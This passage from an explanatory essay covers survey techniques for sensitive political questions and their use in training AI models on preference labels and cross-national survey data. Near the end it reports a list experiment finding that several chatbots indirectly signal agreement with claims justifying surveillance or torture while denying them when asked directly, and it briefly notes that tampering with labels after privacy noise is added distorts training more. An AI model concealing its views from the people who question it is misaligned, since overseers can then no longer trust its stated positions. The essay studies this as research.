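Such refusals can make the estimate less accurate than one from a direct question. Suppose 65% agree that an AI assistant should help users criticise the government, and 30% of those people deny it when asked directly. The direct estimate is then 45.5%. If 30% of everyone who should say "yes" under the die's instructions says "no", the share of "yes" answers falls from 60% to 42%, and the estimate falls to 38%. The die improves on the direct estimate only if fewer than about 22% of them refuse.

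Randomized response may have worked better in Mississippi partly because nobody there had to claim an embarrassing vote that they had not cast. The design avoided the refusals that John and colleagues describe, but it also meant that anyone who gave the embarrassing answer revealed how they had voted.

### Correcting for careless answers

Respondents don't have to incriminate themselves under the crosswise model, so its errors need another explanation. Höglinger and Diekmann asked 1,685 members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ and whether they had ever had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Almost everyone should answer "no" to both questions. Of the nearly 550 people asked each question directly, none reported a transplant and two reported the disease. The crosswise estimates were 8% and 5%. In the same survey, the crosswise estimate of excessive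 drinking was 12 percentage points higher than the estimate from direct questioning, a gap that earlier researchers would have taken as a sign of greater honesty.

Random answers would produce this pattern. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (Atsusaka and Stevenson, 2021) reports estimates that 12% to 30% of respondents answer crosswise questions at random. The highest estimate comes from *Pouring water into wine* (Walzenbach and Hinz, 2019). As with lists, such answers pull the estimate towards 50%. If 30% of people answer at random, a true share of 65% becomes 60.5%, but a true share of 5% becomes 18.5%.

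Atsusaka and Stevenson correct for this with an anchor, a second crosswise question about something whose true frequency the researcher already knows. Suppose the anchor is Chagas disease in a country where nobody has it, and the crosswise estimate is 8%. Half of the people who answer at random will look as if they have had the disease, so 16% must be answering that way. Writing *r* for this share, the corrected estimate for the sensitive question is

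$$\hat{\pi}_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\hat{\pi}-r/2}{1-r}$$

An uncorrected 12.2% then becomes 5%. The correction assumes that people are equally careless on both questions and that careless people pick the two answers equally often. Höglinger and Diekmann found several partial causes of the false positives in their own data. For example, some people sped through the instructions, and the answers to some birthday questions may not have had the expected frequencies. An anchor with a different birthday question might therefore miss part of the error.

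An anchor also cannot make liars honest. The crosswise model misclassified 10.7% of honest players in the prediction game, which implies that about 21% of people answered at random. Correcting for random answers would lower the estimate of cheating from 15% to between 5% and 6%, much further from the true 25%. The same calculation suggests that most attentive cheats still lied under the crosswise model, although about 22% told the truth, roughly twice the rate with a direct question.

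### Under a repressive government, and on a company's platform

Randomized response works only if people understand the procedure, follow it even when it is uncomfortable, and believe that nobody else can see the random result. The last two conditions are hardest to meet under a repressive government. A loyal citizen who rolls a one and must say that they oppose the president takes a risk for a stranger's survey. The crosswise model doesn't require them to say this, but they still have to believe that the interviewer doesn't know their mother's birthday. A state that keeps birth records may well know it, and could then work out the respondent's opinion from their answer. It would be safer to use something the state does not record, such as the result of a coin toss at home.

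On a company's platform, carelessness is probably the bigger problem, because paid respondents have reason to finish quickly. Höglinger and Jann's workers took a median of 6.7 minutes for the whole survey, including the dice game. Privacy also depends on who supplies the random device. A spinner on the screen gives no protection if the company's software chooses where it lands. Höglinger and Jann avoided this in their forced-response format by showing people twelve numbered fields and asking them to pick one in their heads before the instructions appeared. In the unrelated-question format, people used the first digit of an acquaintance's house number. Both methods are sound, but a suspicious respondent has to follow the reasoning to feel safe, and even a simpler promise of encryption did not sway Karpa's respondents in Kazakhstan.

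There is little field evidence from places where answering honestly is most dangerous. Blair, Imai and Zhou (2015), in *Design and Analysis of the Randomized Response Technique*, found surprisingly few applications of the method anywhere, despite half a century of technical work. They surveyed people in Nigeria about militant groups and developed designs that depend less on respondents following the instructions exactly.

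Pollsters in Belarus have used the crosswise model to estimate how many people joined the protests against the government. Belaruspolls' *How the 'Fear Factor' Affects Political Surveys in Belarus* also compares list experiments with direct answers and subtracts the list experiment's margin of error from the gap, which gives a cautious minimum for the effect of fear. This minimum rose from 2.7% in September 2020 to 8.7% in July 2021, as repression increased. The crosswise estimate of protesters needs an anchor more than most crosswise estimates do, because protesters are usually a minority and careless answers inflate small shares. If 5% of people had protested and 12% of respondents answered at random, the estimate would be about 10%.

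Researchers in Iran used the crosswise model to ask about illegal drugs and judged it a success because it produced higher estimates than direct questions. Höglinger and Diekmann list that survey among those that did not check for false positives. The studies that did check took place in the United States and Germany, and truthful respondents in them risked nothing worse than embarrassment or a lost bonus.

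## Randomized preference labels in model training

Software can replace Warner's spinner. When someone picks one of two chatbot responses, a program on their phone can keep the choice with a fixed probability, reverse it otherwise, and send only the result to the developer. The person doesn't have to follow instructions or state a falsehood, which avoids two of the problems that survey researchers had. The developer then trains a model on preference labels that are wrong at a known rate. Much of the published work uses similar arithmetic but adds the randomness after a company already holds the true answers, and for a frightened respondent this difference matters more than any other detail of the method.

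### What epsilon measures

Local differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a person from the label that leaves their phone. The limit is a number called epsilon (ε). Whichever label arrives, it must be at most *e*<sup>ε</sup> times as likely to come from someone who chose one response as from someone who chose the other. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) treats this as a formal version of a survey respondent's plausible deniability. To meet the limit, the program keeps each choice with probability

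$$k = \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

and flips it otherwise. Solving for ε gives ln(*k*/(1 − *k*)), so keeping 70% of labels corresponds to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Warner's spinner had the same ε when it landed on "agree" 70% of the time. In that example, a "yes" raised an observer's estimate that the person agreed from 65% to 81%. The odds rose from 1.86 to 4.33, a factor of 2.33, or *e*<sup>0.85</sup>. One label with this ε can't multiply an observer's odds by more than 2.33, whatever else the observer knows.

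| ε | Labels kept | Most that one label can multiply an observer's odds | Reported share if 60% prefer A | Honest labels that 1,000 flipped ones are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 | 52.4% | 60 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 2.3 | 54.0% | 160 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 | 54.6% | 214 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 | 59.1% | 819 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,981 | 60.0% | 999 |

At an ε of 8, the program flips about one label in 3,000, so it protects hardly anyone.

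### How flipping weakens a learned preference

Flipped labels affect both of the main training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), described in the first section, uses a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a newer variant, instead adjusts the language model directly, making the responses people chose more likely relative to the ones they rejected than they were under the starting model. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) shows that both methods reduce to the same statistical problem under simplifying assumptions, so one example can illustrate both.

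Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, everyone answers honestly, and the program keeps 70% of the labels and flips the rest. Unflipped labels from A's supporters make up 42% of the total (60% × 70%), and flipped labels from B's supporters add 12% (40% × 30%), so A's reported share is 54%. A still gets the higher reward, but the gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is ln(0.54/0.46), or 0.16, instead of the true 0.41. With β at 0.1, training to the optimum would multiply the model's odds of giving A by about 5 rather than 58.

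The reward gap shrinks even more for strong preferences. If everyone preferred A, only 70% of the labels would favor A, and the gap would be ln(0.7/0.3), which equals ε and is the largest gap possible. With a 95% majority, the gap falls from 2.94 to 0.75, so the model would learn a nearly unanimous objection as a fairly mild one.

### The corrected loss and its price

Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, proposed a way to undo the shrinkage by changing the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Zhou and colleagues write the same idea in a form that is easier to follow. Let *z* be 1 if the received label favours A and 0 if it favours B. Before training, replace it with

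$$\tilde{y} = \frac{z-(1-k)}{2k-1}$$

Warner's estimator, applied during training, counts a label for A as 1.75 and a label for B as −0.75 when *k* is 0.7. Someone who chose A then contributes 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 on average, and someone who chose B contributes 0.3 × 1.75 − 0.7 × 0.75 = 0, the same values that honest, unflipped labels would have had. In the example, the average is 0.54 × 1.75 − 0.46 × 0.75 = 0.60, and the reward gap returns to 0.41.

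A developer can also leave the labels unchanged and build the flip rate into the model's predictions. With a 30% flip rate, a reward model that estimates that 60% of people prefer A should predict that 54% of the received labels favor A. Chowdhury and colleagues could prove a good error bound for this simpler method only when ε was above a certain threshold. Weng, He and Zhou later proved in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2026) that the method comes close to the best possible accuracy without that restriction, so the special loss is optional.

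Neither method recovers the information lost to flipping. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* that *n* flipped labels are worth (2*k* − 1)²*n* honest ones. When *k* is 70%, that is 16%, so the developer needs just over six times as many labels for the same accuracy. The 17 or so people who worked on each prompt in OpenAI's study would count as fewer than three. A reward model can make up for some of the lost information by learning from similar prompts, but that helps least on unusual subjects.

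The correction also recovers only what people told the program. If 30% of A's supporters choose B out of fear, 42% of the choices favour A. Random flipping raises that share to 46.8%, and the corrected loss brings it back to 42%, which still understates A's support. Zhou and colleagues generalize this result with an error bound that includes a term for labels that were already false before the noise was added. Collecting more data does not reduce that term.

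False labels distort the estimate more if they enter after the flip, because the correction magnifies them. Changing 5% of all labels from A to B lowers the estimate by 5 points if done before the flip and by 12.5 points if done after. Someone tampering with the data to gain influence would therefore have more effect by changing labels after the flip.

### Many labels from one person

An ε of 0.85 describes one label, but raters usually supply many. In OpenAI's study, each person's rankings amounted to between 30 and 120 comparisons. If ten of someone's labels all depend on the same political opinion, an observer who goes with the majority, and tosses a coin if there is a tie, will identify that opinion 90% of the time, compared with 70% from a single label. In the worst case the epsilons add up, so ten labels at 0.85 give a total ε of 8.5.

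Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that the obvious remedy, dividing a fixed ε among all of a person's labels, works badly. To keep the total ε at 0.85 over ten labels, the program could leave each label unchanged with a probability of only 52.1%, barely better than a coin toss. If 1,000 people give one label each, the developer gets the equivalent of 160 honest labels. If the same people give ten each under the same total ε, the developer gets the equivalent of 18. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error grows roughly with the square root of the number of labels per person.

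Their alternative averages each person's influence on the model, removes outliers and adds noise to the combined result. They tested it on a summarization task with 1,800 users and 50 labels per user, using GPT-4 to judge the summaries. At an ε of 3, every private method they tested won less than half the time against the starting model. At an ε of 8, their own method won 63% of the time with one small model. However, an ε of 8 provides little protection in the worst case, and the trainer still needs everyone's raw labels.

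### An experiment on World Values Survey answers

Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, to predict answers to 94 questions from the World Values Survey. They combined the answers to each question into a single label, normally the median answer, and had an AI model rewrite each question 20 times, which produced 1,500 training examples and 380 test examples.

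They compared three mechanisms. Randomized response sometimes replaced the median with another answer. The exponential mechanism drew a label at random, with higher probability for answers that more people had given. DP-SGD left the labels unchanged and added noise to each model update during training. The table gives the lowest error each mechanism reached with Qwen3.5-9B, as a fraction of the answer scale.

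| Method | Lowest error | ε at which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.0917 | none |
| Randomized response | 0.0891 | 16 |
| Exponential mechanism | 0.1289 | 32 |
| DP-SGD | 0.1453 | 512.8 |

Randomized response gets its best result at an ε of 16, where it slightly outperforms training without privacy but changes almost no labels. On a question with four possible answers, the chance of changing a label is 3/(*e*<sup>ε</sup> + 3). At an ε of 9, fewer than one of the 1,500 labels would change on average. At 16, the chance that even one changes is about 1 in 2,000, so the method is effectively the same as training without privacy. Qi and colleagues used a single random seed, so the small improvement is probably luck.

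A second test gives better evidence of how much real noise harms training. Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers from international opinion surveys and measured how closely its answers matched each country's distribution, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score rose from 0.686 before training to 0.843 after training without privacy protection. With randomized response, it reached 0.836 at an ε of 5 but only 0.748 at an ε of 1, so the stronger protection eliminated about 60% of the improvement.

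### Private DPO at low values of epsilon

Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, got much better results from strong protection. In ordinary DPO, each label pushes the model towards the chosen response. Their method, PrivDPO, usually pushes a little harder than that and sometimes pushes the other way, with the sizes set so that the average push is unchanged. They tested it on a dataset of 161,000 comparisons between chatbot replies. These are the results for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters:

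| Method | Reward margin | Test preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.393 | 64.8% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 0.316 | 63.6% |
| Flipped labels without correction, ε = 1 | 0.109 | 60.3% |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 0.154 | 59.4% |
| Flipped labels without correction, ε = 0.5 | 0.040 | 58.6% |

The reward margin measures how much more strongly the model favours the responses people chose than it did before training. Uncorrected flipping at an ε of 1 cuts this margin by almost three quarters, the shrinkage described above. PrivDPO also worked with a 32-billion-parameter model. At an ε of 0.5, it predicted 65.2% of preferences correctly, compared with 55.5% for uncorrected flipping.

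Jiang and colleagues conclude that randomizing the push is better than randomizing the label. But their two pushes, and the probabilities of each, are algebraically identical to what a developer would get by flipping the label and then applying the corrected loss. They tested label flipping only without the correction, so the table shows the benefit of correcting for the noise, not of adding it later. A developer who received labels already flipped on people's phones should be able to train an equally good model, at least with the single pass through the data that Jiang and colleagues used. Their ε covers only one label at a time, and they leave protecting all of a person's labels to future work.

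### Who holds the raw answers

PrivDPO, the World Values Survey experiment and Zhang and colleagues' method all rely on a trusted party to hold the true answers and add the noise afterwards. This protects people against outsiders who study the finished model. Jiang and colleagues tried an attack that guesses which response a person preferred. After ordinary DPO, the attack's accuracy rose by 9.8 points more on the training examples than on new ones, a sign that the model had memorized some of the labels. With PrivDPO at an ε of 0.5, the difference was 0.01 points.

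This does not help a respondent who fears the police, because the company still stores the true answers. An official with a warrant, a hacker or a disloyal employee can read them without using the model. If the phone randomly flips some labels before sending them, these people will find only the randomized labels. Wu and colleagues study the local version for a similar reason, because some people may be unwilling, or legally unable, to share raw feedback.

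Developers have a reason to prefer the trusted collector, though. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, as labels are added, the extra error from privacy falls faster when a trusted collector adds the noise than when each person's device does. Quadrupling the number of labels cuts that error to about a quarter in the first case, but only to half in the second.

Randomly flipping answers on the respondent's phone might give a frightened person a reason to answer honestly, but only if they believe that the program works as the developer promises and that nobody is monitoring the phone. The protection also depends on ε, since a company could truthfully advertise on-device privacy at an ε of 8 and still receive almost every answer unchanged. Adding noise to the World Values Survey now cannot make its answers more honest, because respondents gave them to interviewers long before anyone trained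 a model on them.

### Do people answer differently?

Most studies of how people react to differential privacy examine whether they would share their data, not whether they would tell the truth. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020) asked online workers whether they would give a health app 14 pieces of information, such as income and substance use, but never asked for the information itself. *I need a better description* (2021) asked 1,208 workers a similar question after showing most of them a description of differential privacy. None of the descriptions specified whether noise was added before or after the data was collected.

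*Models Matter* (2024) explains that difference to people, and cautions against judging an explanation by how many of them it persuades to share their data. For example, a patient who worries about law enforcement should ideally refuse if a central collector will hold the raw data.

*The Privacy Elasticity of Behavior*, by Dekel, Cummings and colleagues, measured behaviour instead of intentions. Participants in a laboratory game contributed money to a common pool, and the study estimated how their contributions responded to small changes in privacy. The experimenters added noise to the contributions they announced publicly, as Dekel explains in *Differential Privacy in Economics Experiments*. Measuring behaviour comes closer to a real test, but looking generous in front of other players is very different from criticising a government.

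The randomized response surveys in the previous section provide better evidence, because many of them meet the same definition. The design with a die has an ε of ln 5, or about 1.6, and the crosswise example has an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1. Yet forced response got no more of the people who cheated in the dice game to admit it than a direct question did, and the crosswise model got only somewhat more. The coin design in Mississippi gave the most accurate estimate, but it didn't meet the definition at any ε, because a "no" revealed the voter's true answer. A formal guarantee evidently isn't enough to make people answer honestly, and an estimate can be accurate without one.

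No experiment appears to have tested whether people give different preference labels when their own device flips them. A developer could run one without much difficulty by randomly assigning 2,000 people to an ordinary comparison of two responses and another 2,000 to one with on-device flipping at 70%, then comparing the corrected shares. The difference would have a margin of error of about 6 points, small enough to detect the 18-point bias in the first section's example but too large to detect many of the biases that Blair and colleagues found typical. A third group, told that the company would add noise only after collecting their answers, would show whether respondents care when the noise is added.

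## Cross-national surveys from authoritarian states, and models built on them

Most surveys from authoritarian countries contain no list experiment, spinner or other protection for respondents. Interviewers asked people directly, usually in their homes, what they thought of the government. Researchers have tried to work out which answers to believe by looking at who skipped a question, whose answers conflict, and who respondents thought they were talking to. Anyone who trains a model on these surveys needs to know how well the checks work.

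### Missing questions and official interviewers

Governments can shape survey data before anyone answers. Most Arab states are authoritarian, and *Why do you ask?* notes that this limits where researchers can run surveys, who may run them and what they may ask.

The World Values Survey expects every country to use its full core questionnaire. According to its documentation for Egypt (World Values Survey, 2014), a country may leave out at most 12 questions. In the seventh wave, the Egyptian team left out about 35. The World Values Survey's *Survey Methodology Report* explains that all of them were sensitive for security or cultural reasons. The numbering in the data files (World Values Survey, 2024) shows that one of them was about confidence in the government. It isn't clear whether officials ordered the cuts or the researchers made them as a precaution.

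In 2008, the Information and Decision Support Center, a body attached to the Egyptian cabinet, carried out the interviews. The records list 3,050 starting addresses and 3,050 complete interviews, so apparently nobody refused. The records may leave out households that interviewers replaced, but some people may also have felt unable to turn away a visitor from a government office. For the seventh wave, the Egyptian Research and Training Center did the fieldwork, and 22% of the households it approached refused.

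Respondents also have reason to doubt that they are anonymous. Under the World Values Survey instructions, they may decline to give a name or telephone number, but the interviewer still records the address so that supervisors can check the work.

### Counting the people who don't answer

Someone who is afraid to criticise the government can say "don't know". Shen and Truex (2021), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, used this to compare countries. They took three World Values Survey questions that assess the regime, on confidence in the government, respect for human rights and how democratic the country is. They then took three harmless ones, on trust in other people, satisfaction with life and confidence in television. Their index is

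$$\text{index} = \text{nonresponse on regime questions} - \text{nonresponse on harmless questions}$$

where each term is an average over three questions. If 9% of people skip the regime questions and 4% skip the harmless ones, the index is 5 points. The subtraction is meant to remove people who skip questions because they have no opinion or don't understand them.

In Shen and Truex's 59 national samples from authoritarian countries, the index averaged 2.2 points, compared with 1.4 in full democracies. A few countries account for most of the difference. China scored among the highest in 2001, 2007 and 2012, and Morocco, Jordan and Egypt also had high scores in some years. Singapore, Thailand, Kuwait and Zimbabwe had scores similar to those of democracies. Scores were 2 to 4 points lower in authoritarian countries that elected their ruler than in those that did not, but they were not reliably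 higher under more repressive governments.

Shen and Truex conclude that questions about the regime may not be very sensitive in many authoritarian countries, and that fewer people may be feigning support than Kuran's theory suggests. *Survey Research in the Arab World* gives some support to this view, because it finds systematically missing answers in every region and under every kind of regime.

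The index has the least data where the danger is greatest because, as Shen and Truex acknowledge, the harshest governments don't allow the survey at all. When a survey left out one or two of the six questions, they estimated the missing nonresponse rates statistically, and they dropped any sample with fewer than four of the questions.

### How danger can turn silence into praise

*On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates* (Shamaileh 2024) argues that a low nonresponse index is weak evidence that people are answering honestly. If everyone knows which answer the government wants, saying "don't know" is itself a mild criticism, so frightened respondents will avoid it.

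Shamaileh puts the possible answers in the order a government would prefer them: 1 is strong criticism, 2 is mild criticism, 3 is "don't know", 4 is mild support and 5 is strong support. Each person dislikes moving away from their true opinion, *t*, and also fears moving away from 5. If both costs grow with the square of the distance, the best answer is a weighted average of the two positions:

$$x = \frac{c\,t + 5d}{c + d}$$

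Here *c* is how much the person minds speaking falsely and *d* is how dangerous it is to displease the government. Take a strong critic, with *t* at 1 and *c* at 0.5, who gives whichever answer is closest to *x*:

| Danger (*d*) | *x* | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Strong criticism |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | Mild criticism |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | "Don't know" |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | Mild support |

Nonresponse therefore rises at first and then falls as danger increases, while falsification keeps growing. Shamaileh simulated 1,000 democracies and 1,000 autocracies, all with the same spread of private opinions. The average index was 2.5 points in the democracies and 2.9 in the autocracies, roughly the pattern Shen and Truex found in real data. In one highly repressive simulated state, 42% of people were critical in private and none said so, yet its index matched that of a simulated democracy.

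Real surveys contain similar cases. Britain, Iraq and Uzbekistan all have a low index. Many people in Britain and Iraq said they lacked confidence in their government. In Uzbekistan, fewer than 3% said so, and fewer than 2% skipped the question. In Pakistan in 2001, many people skipped it, but more than half of all respondents expressed little or no confidence.

The argument depends on governments treating silence as disloyal. Shamaileh accepts that if they punish only open criticism, "don't know" is a safe answer and the index should work. In Karpa's experiment in Kazakhstan, a reminder of surveillance made people more likely to choose "prefer not to answer", which suggests that silence still feels safer than criticism in at least some authoritarian states. Shamaileh also finds that people report more confidence in their government where speech is less free, but propaganda could produce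 that pattern without anyone lying. A high index is therefore some evidence of self-censorship, but a low one could reflect either honesty or widespread fear.

### Looking for contradictory answers

Baik and Shen look for people whose answers conflict. Their method, latent profile analysis, assumes that the respondents are a mixture of several hidden groups, each with its own typical answers. If *y*<sub>i</sub> is one person's set of answers and *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of people in group *k*, the model is

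$$f(y_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, f_k(y_i \mid \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

where μ<sub>k</sub> holds the group's average answers and σ²<sub>k</sub> measures how much its members vary around them. Software finds the shares and averages that best fit the data, and the researchers choose the number of groups. Under an authoritarian government, Baik and Shen expect to find supporters, open critics, and people who praise the government on sensitive questions but criticise it on milder ones. They treat the last group as likely falsifiers.

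This requires strong assumptions. Supporters must have no reason to falsify, falsifiers must answer the milder questions honestly, and contradictory answers must indicate falsification. Baik and Shen themselves call the last assumption flawed. They also count "don't know" as a neutral answer, which groups cautious people with those who are truly neutral.

They first tested the method on 1,000 simulated people, about 30% of them falsifiers, and it classified 96% of them correctly. It misclassified 45 people, and for 37 of those it gave the wrong classification a probability of more than 99%. They had built the theory's assumptions into the simulation, so the test shows only that the method works if the theory is right.

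For a real test, they used a Chinese survey that was under way in Shanghai in 2006 when the city's Communist Party chief was purged. Of the people interviewed before the purge, 67% agreed that it is always correct to follow the government, compared with 83% of those interviewed afterwards.

| Group | Before the purge (119 people) | After the purge (281 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent supporters | 63% | 65% |
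| Open non-supporters | 37% | 6% |
| Likely falsifiers | none found | 29% |

Most of the open critics seem to have started hiding their views. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because the first sample is small and Baik and Shen merged the groups their software found, four before the purge and six after it, into these categories.

The 29% can't be subtracted from a poll result as a correction. Agreement with the question about following the government rose by only 16 points, so many of the likely falsifiers either would have agreed anyway or did not agree even after the purge. Some of the consistent supporters may also be hiding their views. Baik and Shen recommend using the method to estimate rough proportions and to identify questions that need caution. Their one test on the World Values Survey used American answers from 2017. Republican voters were unusually likely to give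 a neutral answer about the effect of immigrants on the country (46%, against an average of 17% over eight questions). Those neutral answers could reflect politeness or real ambivalence.

Other researchers have tried to correct the figures. *Measuring the impact of self-censorship on political party support in Afrobarometer data* sorts answers from 34 African countries by whether the interview showed signs of self-censorship. An algorithm learns how different kinds of people vote from the interviews without such signs, then re-estimates the answers in the rest. The ruling party's lead over the opposition changed by more than 10 points in nine countries and by little or nothing in some others. The correction assumes that people who show no signs of self-censorship are telling the truth, which Shamaileh's model gives reason to doubt.

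### Whom respondents think they are talking to

Afrobarometer, which surveys opinion across Africa, ends each interview by asking who the respondent thinks sent the interviewer. By then the interviewer has said they work for an independent organisation. Tannenberg (2017), in *The autocratic trust bias*, analysed more than 140,000 of these interviews in 36 countries. Of the respondents, 53% thought the government had sent the interviewer, 32% thought someone independent had, and 15% didn't know.

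In a 2013 survey in Guinea, 45% of people said they trusted the president "a lot". The figure was 56% among those who suspected the government of running the survey and 31% among those who did not. In Ghana, which is much more democratic, the two groups differed by only 4 points. *The autocratic bias* (Tannenberg, 2022) finds this pattern among more than 228,000 people in 37 African countries, after accounting for differences such as age, education and poverty. In less democratic countries, people who suspected the government reported more trust in the leader and the ruling party, less trust in the opposition, and less corruption in the president's office. In the survey round with the best data on harmless questions, they were no more or less likely to trust their neighbours.

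These suspicions weren't randomly assigned, so fear isn't the only possible explanation. A loyal citizen of a one-party state might both trust the president and assume that any official-looking visitor comes from the government. Kenya provides some evidence against this loyalty explanation. In 2003 and 2005, Kenyans who suspected that the government was behind the survey showed no significant difference in reported trust in the president. After the political violence of 2007–08, those with this suspicion were 12 points more likely than others to say that they trusted him a lot. But Sudan, one of the most repressive countries in the data, showed the reverse pattern. Researchers who compared Afrobarometer's answers with those from official surveys in eight African countries also found no systematic bias among people who suspected government involvement.

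Even where the gap is real, it doesn't measure all the falsification. People who believe a survey is independent may still worry about who will see their answers, so 31% could be too high for Guinea. Tannenberg also notes that the other group could be the one misreporting, for example by exaggerating hardship to a visitor who might bring aid.

An AI developer could add the same question to its own surveys at almost no cost. If respondents who think a government will see the results are much more likely than other respondents to favor a chatbot that refuses political questions, the developer at least has a warning that some of them may be falsifying their preferences.

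### A false average as a training target

AI researchers have used these surveys to measure whether language models reflect opinions outside the countries that build them. In 2023, a group at Anthropic released GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's international polls. They compared the distribution of a model's answers with that of respondents in each country. An early Anthropic model's answers were closest to those of respondents in the United States and some European and South American countries, which suggested that it underrepresented opinions from elsewhere.

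Researchers now also train models to close such gaps, an aim they often call cultural alignment. The work on simulating national survey answers described in the first section does this, as does the privacy experiment in the previous section. If *q*(*a*) is the share of a country's respondents who gave answer *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the probability that the model gives it, a common way to train the model is to minimise

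$$L = -\sum_a q(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

This is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the recorded shares, whether or not the respondents were honest.

Suppose that 3% of respondents in Uzbekistan said they lacked confidence in the government when 30% privately did. A model that gives the critical answer 3% of the time has a loss of 0.13 on the survey answers, while one that gives it 30% of the time, matching private opinion, has a loss of 0.38. Training on these answers will push the second model towards the first, and a benchmark based on them will count this as better cultural alignment.

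How researchers prepare the data can add to the error. Suppose a survey reaches 50 supporters and 50 critics of a government, but 20 of the critics answer "don't know". If researchers drop those answers, supporters make up 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5%. If researchers train on only the median answer, as in the privacy experiment, falsification has no effect until it moves the median, and then the model learns the false answer as the country's only view. When a government has kept a question out of the survey, the model extrapolates from other questions or other countries.

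Whether falsified survey answers are a problem depends on what the model is for. Predicting the next official poll requires a model that reproduces the falsification, but deciding how a chatbot should treat criticism of officials does not. A chatbot trained on falsified answers could also help sustain the falsification. In Kuran's theory, people stay silent partly because they think few others agree with them, and such a chatbot would tell a user who asked what most people in the country think that almost everyone supports the government.

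### Language models in place of respondents

Some researchers survey a language model in place of people, a practice called silicon sampling. They give the model a profile, such as a 43-year-old man who is slightly liberal and doesn't attend church, and ask it to answer a survey question as that person would. They repeat this for thousands of profiles and add up the answers.

Simulated respondents tend to give socially desirable answers even more often than real ones do. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) tested whether changing the prompts could bring simulated answers closer to those of the human sample. They had three models answer ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, using 5,441 profiles. Asking in neutral language what "this respondent" would think brought the answers closer for two of the three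 models. Reversing the wording had mixed effects, and urging the model to be sincere or to think analytically had no consistent benefit. Most of the improvements did not reliably extend beyond the ten questions.

This work scores simulations against what people told interviewers, and respondents may have softened their views on race or immigration. If so, a simulation that matches the survey perfectly reproduces their bias, and one that gives slightly less socially acceptable answers might be closer to their private views but would score worse.

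Survey methods that make people more candid may not work on models. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave people and eleven language models short descriptions of invented individuals that varied several characteristics at once, such as nationality, religion and job. People reveal more prejudice this way because nobody asks them about it directly. German respondents kept more social distance from Muslims and from people from mainly Muslim countries. Some models did the opposite, and rated people from Syria significantly more favourably than people from Poland or Ukraine. Weeber and colleagues think that explicit mentions of a disadvantaged group trigger the socially desirable behaviour that models learn in later training. A company that used such models to estimate Germans' attitudes to immigrants could get the direction of the prejudice wrong.

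### List experiments on language models

*Hidden Topics* uses a list experiment to look for views that the models themselves don't express when asked directly. Each model gave the number of statements it agreed with on a list of two truths and two falsehoods, all obvious, such as the falsehood that the Earth is flat. In other runs, the list also included the claim that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5, with 100 runs for each version of the list.

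All three models gave significantly higher counts when the list included the claim about mass surveillance. Claude and Gemini also showed some agreement with the other three claims, while GPT-5 showed almost none. When asked direct yes-or-no questions, Claude approved of none of the four claims, and GPT-5 and Gemini approved only of surveillance. Adding the false statement that the Sun rises in the west didn't change the counts, so the models weren't simply giving higher numbers for longer lists.

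The gap for Claude resembles the one researchers found for support of the leadership in China, but the explanation must be different. A language model has no police or neighbours to fear, and the 100 runs are repeated samples from one system rather than 100 respondents with their own opinions. Training may have taught Claude to say "no" when asked directly about torture without affecting how it counts statements. The claims are also weak, since many people who oppose torture would accept that it can "sometimes" be justified in an extreme case. *Hidden Topics* describes the results as tendencies that may affect a model's output rather than as true beliefs.

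Adding an obviously true statement as a second placebo would make the method more convincing. It should raise the average count by exactly 1, and any other result would show that the model counts badly. Even with this check, the experiment measures only the model and cannot show whether the people whose answers went into the training data were honest.

### Opinions that nobody recorded

Simulated respondents can't solve this problem, because countries with very different opinions can produce the same survey results. Suppose 20% of people tell interviewers that citizens should be free to criticise the government. Perhaps 20% believe it and all of them say so, or 40% believe it and half of them hide it, or 80% believe it and three quarters of them hide it. The recorded answers are the same in all three cases, so a model trained on them will learn the same thing. Neither more interviews of the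 same kind nor a more capable model would help.

Language models also learn from anonymous posts, memoirs and the writing of emigrants, which may contain opinions that people would never give an interviewer. A model could use these to guess at what a survey missed. But people who write such things are rarely typical of their country, and censors remove some of what they publish at home. If a developer asked the model to simulate citizens who believed nobody would find out what they said, their answers might well become more critical. Without better evidence from people in that country, the developer could not tell whether the answers were too critical or not critical enough.

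## Group deliberation, conformity and fear

In most of the surveys described so far, people answer individually. Some projects aim to get more considered opinions by having people discuss a subject together before they answer. Discussion could also make their answers more or less honest.

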